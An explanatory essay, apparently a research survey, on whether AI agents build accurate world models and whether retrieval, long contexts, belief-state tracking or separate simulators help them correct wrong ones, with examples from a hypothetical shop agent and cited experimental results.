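In the proof, the agent chooses between goals that it can't achieve together. In a shop, it might have to bet either that at most six of its next ten orders will arrive on time or that at least seven will. An agent that's good at achieving goals picks the likelier side, so we can move the dividing line until it switches and estimate the probability of an on-time delivery from that point. With more orders, the estimate is finer, and an agent that slightly misjudges the odds will pick the wrong side of more bets.

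Suppose an event has a probability of 50%. An agent that does 80% as well as a perfect one over 51 sub-goals (δ = 0.2, n = 51) must have a model that estimates this probability to within about 11 percentage points. Over 201 sub-goals, the error must be under 6 points. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as a perfect one needs a model accurate to about 3 points if it maintains that performance over 5,001 sub-goals.

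Rare events are an exception. If a machine has a 1% chance of breaking each day, the error bound at n = 201 and δ = 0.2 is about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the probability. An agent could meet the standard of competence and still act as if the machine never broke. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can choose perfectly for goals it must reach with its first action, even if its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. This matches the planner with γ = 0, which never uses its model.

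They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the environment's dynamics with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem shows that an agent that is already competent has an accurate model, but not that an agent with a wrong model will correct it, or that more reasoning would help it do so. An agent that has just started work in unfamiliar software may fail completely at many goals there. In that case δ is 1, the right-hand side of the formula is infinite, and the theorem puts no limit on how wrong the agent's model can be. The theorem also implies that an agent with a badly wrong model can't be competent at many long goals, which is a reason to expect failures before repair.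 Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn the dynamics well enough in advance, the agent will have to learn on the job, and the speed at which it can interact with the environment limits how fast it learns.

The assumptions also fail to hold in much of ordinary business. They require the dynamics to stay fixed, but a supplier can move its warehouse. They also require the agent to see the whole state, which a shop agent never does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment, but such an extension still concerns agents that are already competent.

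### Do language models learn the rules at all?

Some researchers doubt that language models ever acquire a world model that an agent could repair. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that they lack stable, reliable models of the world. The taxi study by Vafa and colleagues supports this view, because their network predicted routes well even though the street map implied by those routes was impossible. A model that predicts well without learning the underlying rules will do badly when circumstances change, and more reasoning won't reveal the rules it missed.

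The Decoder notes that a critic can read GPT-5.5's *Breakout* theory in the early ARC-AGI-3 runs as a sign that the model blends patterns from its training data instead of forming abstract rules. The same critic could see Opus 4.7's lucky win in those runs as a sign that it follows correlations instead of causes. The article also cites Apple research in which reasoning models failed at puzzles beyond a certain complexity and reasoned less about them as they got harder.

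Each part of this case has a good reply. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate street map inside the taxi network, and traced the network's bad routes to losing track of the taxi's position. Richens and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recovered the positions on a game board from a network's internal activity. They also point out that representing the current state is different from knowing what an action will do to it, so neither finding is enough to show that the network had learned the dynamics. Astra's results are stronger evidence of learned dynamics, because its replays show it working out what actions do in unfamiliar games and using that knowledge in later moves. The results also weaken any argument that treats the failures of early 2026 as typical of language models.

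The theorem suggests that both sides may be right about different tasks. A system can predict the next step very well without an accurate model of the whole environment, as the sceptics say, but no agent can succeed at a wide range of goals that take many steps without one. So the same language model could have good rules for one environment and poor ones for another, and a high score on next-step prediction would not show which. A better test of the taxi network would be to request unfamiliar trips with several stops in a fixed order and check whether its routes reach them in that order.

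## Does retrieving documents correct a wrong world model?

An agent can look up some rules of its environment instead of discovering them all by trial and error. In *retrieval*, software fetches documents or records and adds them to what a language model reads before it answers or acts. These documents can supply new evidence, whereas *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) points out that longer thinking creates none.

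If the shop agent reads on the supplier's website that deliveries take five days, it can correct its belief before it loses a sale. Over the month, the page is worth $29.70 to an agent that plans the whole month and $13.90 to one that follows the reorder rule and now reorders at 70 units instead of 40. The planning agent relies more on the delivery time, so it gains more from a correct page and loses more from a wrong one.

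### Five steps from a search to a better prediction

The page helps only if five things happen. The agent must suspect that it might be wrong about deliveries and then search for the right thing. The search must return a relevant and current page. The agent must then believe the page over its own earlier estimate and plan with the new number, not just repeat it when asked.

A failure at any step leaves the world model unchanged, so the least reliable step limits how often the agent can correct it. Suppose the agent suspects a gap one time in five and succeeds at each later step 95% of the time. It then corrects its model in 16% of cases, and perfecting those later steps would raise this only to 20%. Some systems search automatically before every answer, so the agent doesn't need to suspect a gap. But they still base the search on the task, which favours pages about things the user or agent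 has already thought of.

### Facts and dynamics

The shop agent knows that deliveries take time, so it would naturally ask how long. The answer is technically part of the dynamics, but it is also a simple fact that can be stated on a page by itself, and the agent's model already has a place for it.

Now suppose that a third order within a week triggers a fraud review, which holds the goods for four more days. The agent's model doesn't include this rule, so the agent won't search for it. It will read that deliveries take five days, place three orders in a week, and wait nine days for the last one.

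There are several reasons to expect documents to state the delivery time and omit the review. Customers ask about delivery times. Instructions tell readers what to do, and an automatic review requires nothing from them. Rules of this kind also depend on combinations of actions and circumstances, and a system with 20 actions and 50 relevant conditions has 1,000 combinations to describe. A supplier may keep a fraud check quiet on purpose. Sometimes the effect comes from two systems that different teams maintain, so nobody knows the whole rule. (Automatic rules in business software raise the same problem.)

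Better reasoning can help a little here. An agent might search for "what could delay an order?" without having any particular cause in mind, and that search could find a page about reviews, but only if someone has written one.

### When the text doesn't contain the answer

A search often returns text that is on the right topic but doesn't settle the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text would be sufficient if it also said that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

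Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, classified whether each text was sufficient to answer its question, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. In Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient text. Across the three datasets, raising the text limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens had almost no effect on the share of questions with sufficient text.

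Retrieval also made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this is an improvement, since the models also answered more questions correctly. But when the retrieved text was insufficient to answer the question, they tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text at all may make a model more confident.

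Making the model decline whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the leading models still got 35–62% of those questions right, often from memory. Combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence worked better, raising the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by 2–10%. The models tested are now old. A text can also meet the definition of sufficient and still be false, which matters for agents. A page that gives a two-day delivery time fully answers a question about delivery, even if the true time is five days.

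### When a document contradicts the agent

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models could tell a correct document from a false one. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts and compared six models' answers with and without the documents.

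When their own answer was wrong and the document was right, the models adopted the document's answer 79–90% of the time. But when their own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o still adopted the document's answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. If the two situations were equally common, 60% of the documents GPT-4o followed would be correct, compared with 74% for Claude Opus.

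The models relied partly on plausibility, and were generally less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from their own. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It adopted the document's answer when that was 30 mg or 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

Rejecting documents that differ greatly from its own answer protects an agent from absurd errors, but not from an outdated delivery time, which usually looks plausible. It could also make the agent reject a correct page that reports a large change, such as a delivery time that has gone from two days to twenty. Models were more likely to follow a document when they were less confident in their own answer. This is sensible, but it makes an agent's most confident beliefs the hardest to correct, even when they are wrong.

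Newer models can still be misled by a plausible text that contradicts what they know. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it had to answer from memory fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it also read such a text. *Task Matters* (2025) found that less plausible passages did less harm.

### Do stronger reasoners judge documents better?

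Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, came close to isolating the effect of reasoning. They took 6,828 multiple-choice questions from a school science dataset and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write correct and misleading background statements for each. Two small models then answered the same questions, once with thinking switched on and once with it off. The table shows the percentage they got right.

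| Background supplied | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Hunyuan-7B, no thinking | Hunyuan-7B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| One misleading statement | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Two misleading statements | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| One correct, one misleading | 85.8 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the harm, because two misleading statements lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 19 points with thinking and 11 without. But the thinking version started from a higher score, so it could lose points on questions that the other version already got wrong. It still scored higher in every comparison in the table except one, where the 1.1-point gap could be chance. Misleading text therefore mostly cancelled the benefit of thinking, but performance didn't clearly fall as reasoning got stronger.

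When a correct statement was also present, thinking kept most of its advantage, presumably because the model could compare the false statement with it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking on when it had several documents to read. In 38% of the cases where thinking helped, the version without thinking had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 28% it had missed the most relevant one. So reasoning helps an agent compare documents, but does little to protect it when the only document is false.

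Real search results are messier. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions for which a web search returns conflicting, outdated or unhelpful pages. On one set of 254 questions, search results cut the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 22.4% to 11.0%, but raised GPT-5's from 37.8% to 63.8%. This doesn't show that GPT-5's reasoning made the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 received search results in its prompt while GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search. The researchers also could not rule out that GPT-5 had seen the questions before.

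Changing only the reasoning effort had no clear effect. On a harder set of 111 questions, OpenAI's o3 answered 13 correctly at low effort, 19 at medium and 16 at high. DeepSeek-R1 still got about half of the questions wrong when it received only documents that supported the correct answer, so finding the right page was only part of the difficulty.

A model can even detect that a document is unreliable and still use it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), models read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure such as customer retention. One source backed its estimate with an impossibly narrow margin of error. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw in at least 95% of cases. In the conversation, however, the impossible statistics increased the source's influence by about 74% as much as valid ones did. Claude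 Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible statistics in only 15% of cases, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of those.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. They measured a source's influence on a scale where 0 means the model followed the other sources and 1 means it adopted this source's figure. For Claude Opus 4.5, the checklist cut the influence of sources with impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also cut the influence of sources with valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. An agent also wouldn't normally know in advance which flaw to look for.

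Agents that run their own searches face another risk, because a bad result can shape the next search. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added useless but relevant-looking text to the questions in 11 datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Giving reasoning models tools and a multi-step workflow improved their results on clean questions but worsened them on questions with distracting text. This experiment concerns distraction more than false belief, because the added text wasn't designed to teach a false rule.

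Training can reduce the problem. In the test with relevant-looking distractions, rewarding a small model for correct answers raised its average score from 24.6 to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the useful passage raised the score to 33.4. But an agent that learned to distrust everything it read would also reject correct information. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) found in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* that reasoning models sometimes ignored correct solutions to mathematics problems and went on to reach wrong answers.

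### Agents that follow flawed instructions

In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents written guidance for navigating a village, cooking, playing a dungeon game and using websites. Some of the guidance left out steps, was vague or contained errors, and some was out of date because the environment had changed. Every task was still solvable, and the environment gave clues that the guidance was flawed. The table shows success rates for agents using GPT-4.1 mini and for a small group of people.

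| Guidance | Navigation: agent | Navigation: people | Game: agent | Game: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 96% | 70% | 61% |
| Incorrect | 72% | 72% | 12% | 44% |
| Correct until the environment changed | 65% | 78% | 42% | 78% |
| None | 30% | 44% | 16% | 33% |

Flawed guidance usually beat no guidance, since most of it was still right. The exception in the table is the game, where the false guidance was a recipe for a weapon that could not work. GPT-4o mini also did worse with incorrect directions than with none, reaching its destination 19% of the time instead of 32%. In the game, people coped much better than the agent with wrong or outdated guidance, though the figures for people are rough because there were only five participants.

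Two examples show how the agents went wrong. In one, the guide, written in summer, said to turn left after some green fir trees and red bushes. It was now winter, and the agent saw firs and bushes covered in snow, decided that they did not match, and walked past the turning. In the other, a cooking guide said to get corn from the farm. The agent saw that the corn there was not ripe and then found corn in the shop, but refused to buy it because the guide said that corn came from the farm.

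More planning did not solve the problem, though it did not consistently amplify the harm from incorrect guidance either. Fu and colleagues compared an agent that alternated between thinking and acting with one that also broke the task into planned steps. With incorrect directions in navigation, the planning agent lost 31 points and the other agent lost 13. With incorrect guidance in the game, the planning agent lost 46 points and the other agent lost 58. The planning agent also did worse than the other agent in every domain when the guidance was correct, so some of its problems were unrelated to false information.

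Another version of the agent could reflect on its failures and try again, up to three times. With the false weapon recipe, it succeeded 12% of the time, no more often than the agent with a single attempt. Warning agents that the guidance might be wrong raised success in cooking from 48% to 60% when stored ingredients had gone missing, but lowered success with a correct recipe from 65% to 58%. All of these agents used older models, so current agents may well do better. The experiment also did not vary thinking time within a model.

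### Outdated manuals and idealised procedures

Suppose the shop agent has learned from experience that deliveries take five days. It then finds a page that lists a delivery time of two days, but the page was written before the supplier moved its warehouse. If the agent trusts the page, it will order too late again. Other sites may list the same number only because they copied the page.

The agent can do better by treating the page as evidence and checking it against what happens. Suppose it starts 90% sure that the page is still correct, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a delivery has a 5% chance of taking five days if the page is correct and a 90% chance if it is out of date. One five-day delivery divides the odds by 18, leaving them at 1 to 2. A second brings them to 1 to 36, provided that the two delays don't share a temporary cause such as a storm. An agent that reasons well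 could make this calculation, but only if it keeps records of its deliveries and doesn't treat the manual as beyond question.

Some documents are wrong from the start because they describe how people should work rather than how they do. Safety researchers call this the difference between "work as imagined" and "work as done". A warehouse manual might say that staff count incoming goods before updating the stock record, when on busy days they update the record first and count later. An agent that believes the manual will assume that every entry in the record has been counted. A stronger planner might also cut the spare stock, since an exact record seems to make it unnecessary. A newer edition of the manual would probably repeat the error, so the agent would learn more by comparing the record with the shelf or asking the staff.

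### Which flaws retrieval repairs

Retrieval works best when the agent's only problem is too little data. For example, the agent may have seen two deliveries from a supplier whose page summarises thousands. The agent knows what to look up, and the answer is a single number. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, models also usually accepted a correct document over their own wrong answer.

Retrieval is much less reliable when the world model lacks a rule. Someone must have written the rule down, and the agent must find it without knowing it exists. If the search returns only general information about deliveries, the agent may become more confident in a model that is still missing the fraud review.

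When an agent's information is out of date, retrieving a document written after the change corrects its world model immediately, but retrieving an older one can undo a correction the agent has already made from experience.

An agent that is wrong about the current situation needs a live record, such as the courier's tracking page or the stock count, because a manual won't contain the location of today's order. The vending agent that believed its orders had arrived could have checked its inventory. A live record helps only if it is up to date and the agent checks it before acting.

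## Does a longer context correct a wrong world model?

A developer can let the agent read everything instead of searching for a few passages. A language model's *context* is the text it can read at one time, including its instructions, its past actions and their results. A recent model's context can hold months of a small shop's orders, emails and supplier terms.

A long context avoids a common failure of search, which often finds only some of the facts a question needs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used questions that combine two to four facts from different news articles. The ten passages ranked highest by the search contained at least one necessary fact for 82% of the questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from ten passages and 86% from whole articles. The comparison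 favours the long context, because the researchers made sure it included every article the model needed.

A longer context can therefore supply a missing rule or report a recent change. But the agent still has to infer the current state from a history of past events.

### A record that changes four times

Suppose the shop agent reads a 2,000-line stock log, and most of the lines are about other products. Only six lines affect how much tea it thinks the shop has.

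| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rule: counts entered after 6 p.m. are in boxes of 12, and all others are in single units |
| 2 | Monday, 9 a.m.: tea, 60 |
| 410 | Tuesday, 9 a.m.: tea changed to 51 |
| 797 | Wednesday, 9 a.m.: tea changed to 41 |
| 1,203 | Thursday, 9 a.m.: tea changed to 32 |
| 1,604 | Thursday, 7 p.m.: tea changed to 2 |

The shop has two boxes, or 24 units. An agent that overlooks line 1 will think the shop has 2 units, and one that overlooks line 1,604 will think it has 32. Even an agent that finds both lines must check the remaining 396 to be sure that nobody changed the count again. A search for "tea" would return all five counts but not the rule, which doesn't mention tea.

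The log contains all the evidence, but the agent has to work out the answer again each time. Four of the five counts are out of date, and a longer log would contain more outdated counts. A single line reading "tea: 24 units, Thursday, 7 p.m." would be enough for the agent to decide whether to order.

### Does length do harm by itself?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a long text harms a model's performance even when the model can find the right passage. They put the information for a problem at the beginning, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word. With texts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24% lower than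 without the essays.

The essays could have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then blocked the model's access to the filler, so that the only difference from the short version was the distance between the information and the question. Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list, and from 86% to 67% on school mathematics. Du and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that training biases models towards certain positions in a text.

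Larger models were harmed less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics problems and nothing on the addition task, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics problems. The experiment shows that length alone can hurt performance, but these models are all old now, so it doesn't show how much length harms current models.

The remedy was to have the model first copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new conversation that contained only what it had copied. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 36% to 67% on the mathematics problems. This method works only if the model copies everything it needs, which in the tea log means both line 1 and line 1,604.

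### Connecting facts that share no words

The rule and the tea count share no words, and such connections are harder for a model to make in a long text. In *NoLiMa* (2025), a benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, the model must answer a question about a sentence hidden in a long text, and the question uses different words from the sentence. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

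At 32,000 tokens, 11 models scored less than half as high as they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Reasoning didn't prevent the decline. According to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts*, the reasoning model o1 lost almost 70% of its performance at that length, and prompting Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step helped only slightly.

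Some newer models do far better. Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts among unrelated ones in texts of up to a million characters, roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash combined the two facts correctly at least 98% of the time at every length. The unrelated facts were easy to tell apart from the relevant ones, so the researchers also used a harder test, based on NoLiMa, in which models had to cite the lines that supported their answers. Gemini 3 Flash cited the main line in 99.5% of cases and GPT-5 in 95%, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited it in only 65% of cases, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 26%. A model can use a line without citing it, so these figures may understate how often the models used the main line.

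Small models still struggle with long contexts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 31% at 4,000 tokens to 4% at 32,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the flagship GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on long-context reasoning in tests by Artificial Analysis.

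The best models have therefore nearly solved finding and connecting a few fixed facts. None of these tests changes a fact partway through the text, so they don't measure how well the models would keep track of the tea.

### Old observations and early assumptions

An observation can become false before the agent uses it. If the agent counts 24 units of tea on Thursday evening and plans an order on Saturday, the context still contains "24", though customers have been buying tea for two days. Nothing in the text marks the number as out of date. Deleting the oldest text is a crude solution because, in the tea log, it would remove the rule before any of the old counts.

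The agent's own guesses also stay in its context. Laban and Hayashi (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025) split ordinary tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one task, Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

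Fifteen models averaged about 90% when they received the whole task at once and 65% when it came in pieces. With the task in pieces, they often guessed missing details, proposed a full solution too early and kept relying on it after the user had supplied the facts. Their best attempts were only a little worse than with the whole task, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much wider. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations, so committing to a solution too early can do harm long before the context is full.

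*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation. It attributes the losses to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability, and reports that a method for closing that gap greatly reduced the losses. This would solve only part of an agent's problem, because knowing exactly what the shop's owner wants doesn't correct a false belief about deliveries. The simulated users also always supplied every missing fact eventually, and a supplier may not.

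Rereading an assumption can make it look better supported than it is. Suppose an agent gives even odds that an order has arrived, then reads an ambiguous email that is four times as likely if the order has arrived as if it hasn't. The odds should now be 4 to 1 that it has arrived. The agent writes "order arrived" in its notes and later reads the note twice. If it treats each reading as new evidence as strong as the email, the odds rise to 64 to 1, though it has learned nothing since the email. To avoid this, the agent must record where each belief came from.

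### Keeping an estimate of the state

An agent can also keep an estimate of the current state, separate from the log, and revise it after each observation. One such estimate, called a *belief state*, gives the probability of each possible state. If the agent's model of its environment is correct, the belief state is a *sufficient statistic* of the history, which means it keeps everything in the history that matters for choosing the best action, so the agent no longer needs the log.

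Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, put this estimate in a program outside the language model. At each step, the program gives the language model the current probabilities and none of the history. Let b(s) be the probability of state s before the agent takes action a and observes o, and let Z(o | s′, a) be the probability of that observation if the new state is s′. The program makes a Bayesian update in two steps:

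prediction: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

correction: b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) · b̄(x)

The prediction step uses the dynamics, T, to update a belief state's old estimate when the observations behind it are out of date. If the shop sells about 9 units of tea a day, Thursday's count of 24 becomes an estimate of about 15 by Friday evening, with some uncertainty, without a new count. The correction step raises the probability of states that make the new observation likely. Dividing by the sum over all states x makes the probabilities add up to 1.

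Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine on a standard problem with two doors and a tiger behind one of them. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one sound, opening the door that seems safer loses 6.5 points on average. After two matching sounds, that door has a 97% chance of being safe, and opening it gains about 6.7 points on average.

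GPT-4o chose the actions. When it received only the latest sound, it opened a door immediately every time and succeeded in 32 of 40 runs (80%). Its behavior and success rate were the same when it kept its beliefs as free text. With the engine's probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 of 40 runs (95%). However, it succeeded in 21 of 25 runs (84%) in a second set with the engine, so the true advantage may be smaller. On a simulated network attack with 64 possible states, no method was clearly best, though the free-text version had the highest average score.

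The abstract reports gains in both tasks over six other methods, but Chattopadhayay and Halder had the budget to run only two of them. They left out the agent that reads a growing log of its thoughts, actions and observations, so the study doesn't show that a belief state beats a long context. The study also hardly tests the prediction step. The tiger moves only after the agent opens a door, and nothing changes by itself in the network task, so skipping that step made little difference.

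The engine also needs someone to supply its world model, and Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that its guarantees fail if that model is wrong. If T assumes a two-day delivery time but deliveries take longer, the engine would calculate precise probabilities for stock that is still on a lorry. It raises a warning only if an observation is impossible under the world model, not if it is merely unlikely. Because the language model isn't given the history, it also can't detect that lorries keep arriving late. A safer design would use the estimate for everyday decisions and keep the log for checking T when predictions fail.

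A complete list of states also quickly becomes too long. Six yes-or-no facts give 64 states, and thirty give more than a billion, so an agent in a real business would need an approximation.

### One model in two harnesses

The way a context is organised can matter a great deal. On the same day, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises the older parts of long conversations.

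| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. Across the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, so the adapter didn't raise the score by giving the model more text.

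The same two features had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the context limit stayed roughly the same in that test and that the model wrote about a sixth as much. The standard harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI and ARC Prize report only the combined effect, so the contribution of each feature is unknown.

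These results suggest that preserving and organising what an agent has learned can matter far more than giving it more context. The effect may extend beyond OpenAI's models, since TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

The table also bears on whether reasoning makes a flaw worse. In the standard harness, raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled Astra's score, so extra reasoning partly made up for the poor memory. But Astra scored only half as high with low effort as with none, and this drop didn't occur in the adapter. ARC Prize doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, so chance may explain some of the drop. In the adapter, scores were too close to 100% to show much effect from extra reasoning.

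Astra's notes in the standard harness resembled an explicit estimate of the state. One note recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. In another set-up, where Astra could run code, it wrote a program for a maze game that checked its predictions against its observations. A shop agent could use the same check to discover that its delivery time was wrong.

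Preserved reasoning is riskier in a shop than in these games, where nothing changes while the agent is thinking. In a shop, a summary can go out of date as easily as a log. It can also omit the rule about boxes if the agent writes it before knowing that the rule will matter. An agent that keeps its reasoning from Monday also keeps the mistakes in it, and the delivery that would expose a mistake may be five days away.

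## Do language agents decide better with a separate world model to consult?

An agent that knows exactly how much tea is on the shelf still has to predict the effects of its next order. A developer can have a separate simulator make that prediction. Before acting, the agent queries the simulator about an action and uses the predicted result to decide whether to keep or change its plan. The query doesn't affect the real environment.

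A more accurate simulator corrects wrong predictions, but not the agent's mistakes in using it. Suppose the shop agent asks whether a batch ordered today will arrive before the tea runs out. Its question may leave out the two orders it has already placed this week, or it may take "dispatched on Thursday" to mean that the goods arrive on Thursday. It may also skip the simulator before an expensive mistake, or run so many trials that it never places the order.

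### An exact simulator that rarely helped

Qian and colleagues eliminated prediction errors by using a copy of the environment, with the same rules, as the simulator. Their agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, find a target inside a building from a first-person view, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Looking ahead should help on the lake and in Sokoban, because a fall ends the episode and a box pushed into the wrong corner can get stuck permanently.

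Nine models that read images and text each attempted 684 episodes under three conditions. The model was either not told about the simulator, allowed to use it, or told to use it before every action.

| Model | Episodes in which it chose to consult | Success, no simulator | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
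| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could consult a simulator that followed the true rules. Across all nine, access to the simulator turned a failure into a success in 11% of episodes and a success into a failure in 14%.

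Those two figures overstate the simulator's influence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B consulted it in one of 300 navigation episodes, yet the outcome changed in 31% of the 300. Most of those changes must come from ordinary variation between runs or from the extra instructions about the simulator.

Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the paired runs to find out why access helped or hurt. It chose the same main reason as a human reviewer in 82% of 60 cases. When access helped, it mostly improved the agent's plan or its understanding of the current state. When it hurt, agents often repeated the same actions or kept planning without making progress, and some misread the prediction or lost track of the goal. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess. The researchers recommend simulating several competing guesses and keeping the one that best fits the observations. They conclude that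 the main limitation is the agent's judgement about what to simulate, how to interpret the result and when to act on it.

Two features of the experiment may make that judgement look worse than it is. The instructions described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", so an agent that overruled a correct prediction was partly following instructions. Each simulation also used one of the 15 turns in an episode. When simulation was compulsory, GPT-4o-mini made 12.3 simulator calls in an average episode of 14.4 turns, which left it about two turns to act. On the lake, which takes few moves, compulsory simulation raised GPT-5's success from 77% to 91%. Much of the harm from compulsory simulation may therefore come from the loss of turns.

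With optional access to the simulator, GPT-5 improved by 1 point and GPT-5-mini by 2, and no other model improved. GPT-5 gained 64 successes and lost 58, a difference that could easily be chance. Its clearest gain was on the lake, where its success rose to 89%. Writing out its own prediction before each move, without the simulator, achieved part of that gain, raising its success to 82%. Size alone didn't help, since the smallest Qwen model broke even while the two larger ones lost 4 and 6 points. Within each generation of GPT models, the larger one consulted the simulator less often. Qian and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but a model that succeeds more often without the simulator also has less need to consult it.

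They also tried the idea on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never consulted it, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than about a percentage point. Using a better video generator or a prompt that encouraged consultation made almost no difference. Training on 531 successful interactions had a slightly larger effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then consulted the simulator more often and improved from 45% to 48% on the lake task, but it did not improve on a set of image questions left out of the training.

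### When a second opinion helps

Suppose the agent and the simulator each answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a delivery will arrive in time. If the agent always adopts the simulator's answer, its accuracy changes by

P(only the simulator is right) − P(only the agent is right)

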